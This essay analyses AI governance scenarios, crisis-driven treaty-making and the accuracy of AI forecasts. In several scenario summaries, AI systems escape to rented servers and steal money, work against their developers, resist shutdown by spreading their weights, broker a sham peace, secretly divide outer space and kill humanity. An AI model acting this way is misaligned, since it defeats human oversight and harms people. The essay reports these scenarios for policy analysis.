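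That truce survives several accusations of cheating because neither government will risk a war over evidence it cannot confirm. Critics of MAIM fear that uncertain evidence would instead lead to hasty attacks. Both reactions are plausible, and a scenario cannot show which is more likely. The truce is also expensive because governments restrict commercial AI as well. They do this because auditors cannot tell ordinary use of AI from hidden training.

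Diplomacy begins more hopefully in the scenario. In 2027 an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000. The theft is small, but the escape frightens the public, and governments begin to pool money for safety research. In 2029 the American and Chinese leaders agree to stop companies from releasing more capable models to the public and to ban open models trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Companies continue development internally because neither side could verify that the other had stopped.

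The same agreement leads to both endings. In the good ending, researchers find a way to detect deception by AI systems, and dozens of countries sign a licensing treaty in 2031. In the bad ending, the newest systems no longer reason in readable text, and the ban on releases keeps outside researchers from studying them. A new American president then allows a 12-month government trial of the most capable system, and Beijing does the same within days. An agreement that limits only releases could therefore make AI harder to control if it also shut out independent safety researchers.

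### Scenarios that depend on the AI

In *AI 2027*, an American company discovers that its best model, Agent-4, is working against it. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using the model while a Chinese competitor is about two months behind. In the race ending, the committee keeps using it. Agent-4's successor wins the government's trust and arranges a sham peace with its Chinese counterpart, and the AI systems later kill humanity with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down, and the company builds safer models and still reaches superintelligence first.

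Kokotajlo now admits that the slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 does not resist. In the 2026 variant, Agent-4 resists, and three American companies are within a month of each other instead of one being clearly ahead. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, then spreads its weights across the internet and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. Russia, India and Brazil are among those that accept. Iranian drones hit an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, Russia and China threaten a nuclear response, and the United States agrees to negotiate.

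The resulting treaty suggests what hurried verification might require. For several months, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips. Factories need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only approved software. Meanwhile, the AI systems that helped arrange the treaty secretly divide outer space among themselves.

The variant also depends on one company's model, Elara-3, being loyal to people. The variant's author is more optimistic about achieving this than the rest of the AI Futures Project team. Without Elara-3, the treaty could have been a trap, as it was in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo finds the sequence "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic" and thinks the United States might have kept racing, or a world war might have followed. He still takes the story seriously because similar things often happen in the role-playing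 exercises his team runs.

Alliances matter more than AI in World@War. If Western partnerships collapse, China's economy in 2050 is 60% larger than America's, compared with 22% in the programme's main forecast, and African incomes stagnate or fall. The programme concedes that this scenario does not properly account for AI systems outside human control.

In all the scenarios, binding limits come only after a scare, if at all. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scenario writers read each other's work. African Futures and Innovation draws on *AI 2027*, and Juijn, who helped to write the five futures, commented on the variant. A crisis is also a convenient turning point in a story, whereas a treaty that emerged from ten years of routine meetings would be hard to write about.

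### Could a crisis lead to agreement?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis could make binding AI rules possible by making inaction more harmful. During an emergency, a few officials can act quickly, and opponents find it harder to block them. The opportunity is brief because people soon turn their attention elsewhere.

They compare three crises. In 2007–08 banks failed in all the major economies at about the same time, experts understood how the losses were spreading, and central banks already had the power to respond. Governments made the G20 their main economic forum, set up the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter rules for banks.

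The WannaCry attack of May 2017 had a smaller effect. A malicious program locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded a ransom. It disrupted over a third of the hospital trusts in England. A lone researcher stopped it from spreading by registering a web address. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but few international rules followed because no international body had the job of writing them.

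Covid-19 was far worse than either, with more than seven million officially recorded deaths and a true toll perhaps three to five times as high. But governments quarrelled over its origin and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not make them cooperate. Much of the pandemic agreement they later adopted is not binding.

From these cases, Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if it harms all the major powers about equally and has a clear cause. It also helps if people trust the experts and an institution already exists to coordinate the response. Three cases are too few to test four conditions, especially when researchers choose the conditions after seeing the results. But the conditions make sense, and they suggest what governments should do before a crisis.

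The most useful preparation would be a draft treaty. In 2016 governments agreed to phase down a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, and they moved quickly because an American-led draft had existed for years. A draft treaty on AI could define dangerous events and the response to each in advance, leaving leaders to settle only the most disputed numbers. Wilkinson and colleagues also want AI safety institutes to have formal emergency roles, developers to build in ways to shut down their systems, and countries to investigate the causes of accidents together. They recommend direct lines of communication between governments too, and the incident channel of September 2026 is a start.

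They would set up emergency teams of technical experts among allies first. That is realistic but would do little in a crisis between the United States and China. A small joint US-Chinese team would be more valuable, even if it only rehearsed what each side would ask the other after an accident.

### How a crisis could make rivalry worse

An AI accident would probably start with one country's system, so governments might not see it as a shared misfortune. Suppose an American AI agent shut down a Chinese port. Chinese officials would need the developer's records to tell an accident from an attack, and both the developer and the US government would have reasons to withhold them. The dispute could resemble the one over the origin of Covid-19. Respondents to the Council's survey judged the effect of "a serious accident" without knowing whose AI had caused it, and they might have been less hopeful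 if they had known.

An accident might also lead governments to take over their AI companies. More than 60% of the survey's respondents thought an accident would leave frontier AI in fewer hands, and just as many expected this from nationalising a laboratory. Fewer laboratories would be easier to inspect, which could make a treaty easier to design. But state laboratories would also be more secretive, which could make the treaty harder to trust. In Arms Race, secret state projects set the two countries on the path to war.

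If an accident involving a Chinese model caused great damage in the United States, many Americans would take it as proof that their country had to stay ahead. Washington might respond with stricter chip controls, and Beijing would see this as using the accident to hold China back.

A crisis may also be too small or come too late. In the 2026 variant of *AI 2027*, a flawed software update by an AI kills four hospital patients. Congress passes a law on testing, but the international race continues. African Futures and Innovation worries that effective rules may come only after people everywhere have downloaded open models that nobody can switch off. In the darker ending of Plateau, hackers already have a dangerous model by the time governments ban the publication of large ones.

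### How much weight do forecasts deserve?

Most forecasters underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The groups that underestimated it most were the general public and superforecasters, even though superforecasters have the best record of predicting geopolitical events. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd says what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

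In March 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many critics accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks that he too underestimated the rate of progress, including in his figures for the end of 2026.

Some predictions were much closer. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On a hacking test, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. A one-year forecast can therefore be quite accurate, though these were also too low.

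*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February 2026 that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that estimate to about 75% in July. Most of the scenario's other predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's jump to superintelligence would end in mid-2029 instead of late 2027, and at 75% it would end around late 2028. These dates assume that the pace stays the same. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect slower growth in computing power and staff to delay superintelligence further, unless AI speeds up research enough to compensate.

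AI progress has been faster than most experts expected but slower than the most aggressive scenario described. Plateau already looks doubtful, because progress in that scenario had nearly stalled by late 2026. This record is a good reason to take early dates for very capable AI seriously, but 18 months is a short test for claims about 2035.

The record also covers forecasts of technology rather than politics. Superforecasters are good at geopolitics and still misjudged AI, and the Council's respondents, who know more about diplomacy than about AI, may have made the same mistake. If AI moves faster than they expect, governments will have less time to build the inspection tools that a treaty needs, which would make weak governance more likely. But accidents would also come sooner, and most respondents thought an accident would bring the rules closer together.

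The forecast of fragmented rules deserves more weight than any of the detailed scenarios, because it only requires present conditions to continue, while a scenario requires many things to happen in turn. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has an 11% chance. Scenarios are more useful for their individual assumptions, such as whether inspectors can verify a pause, than for their endings or dates.
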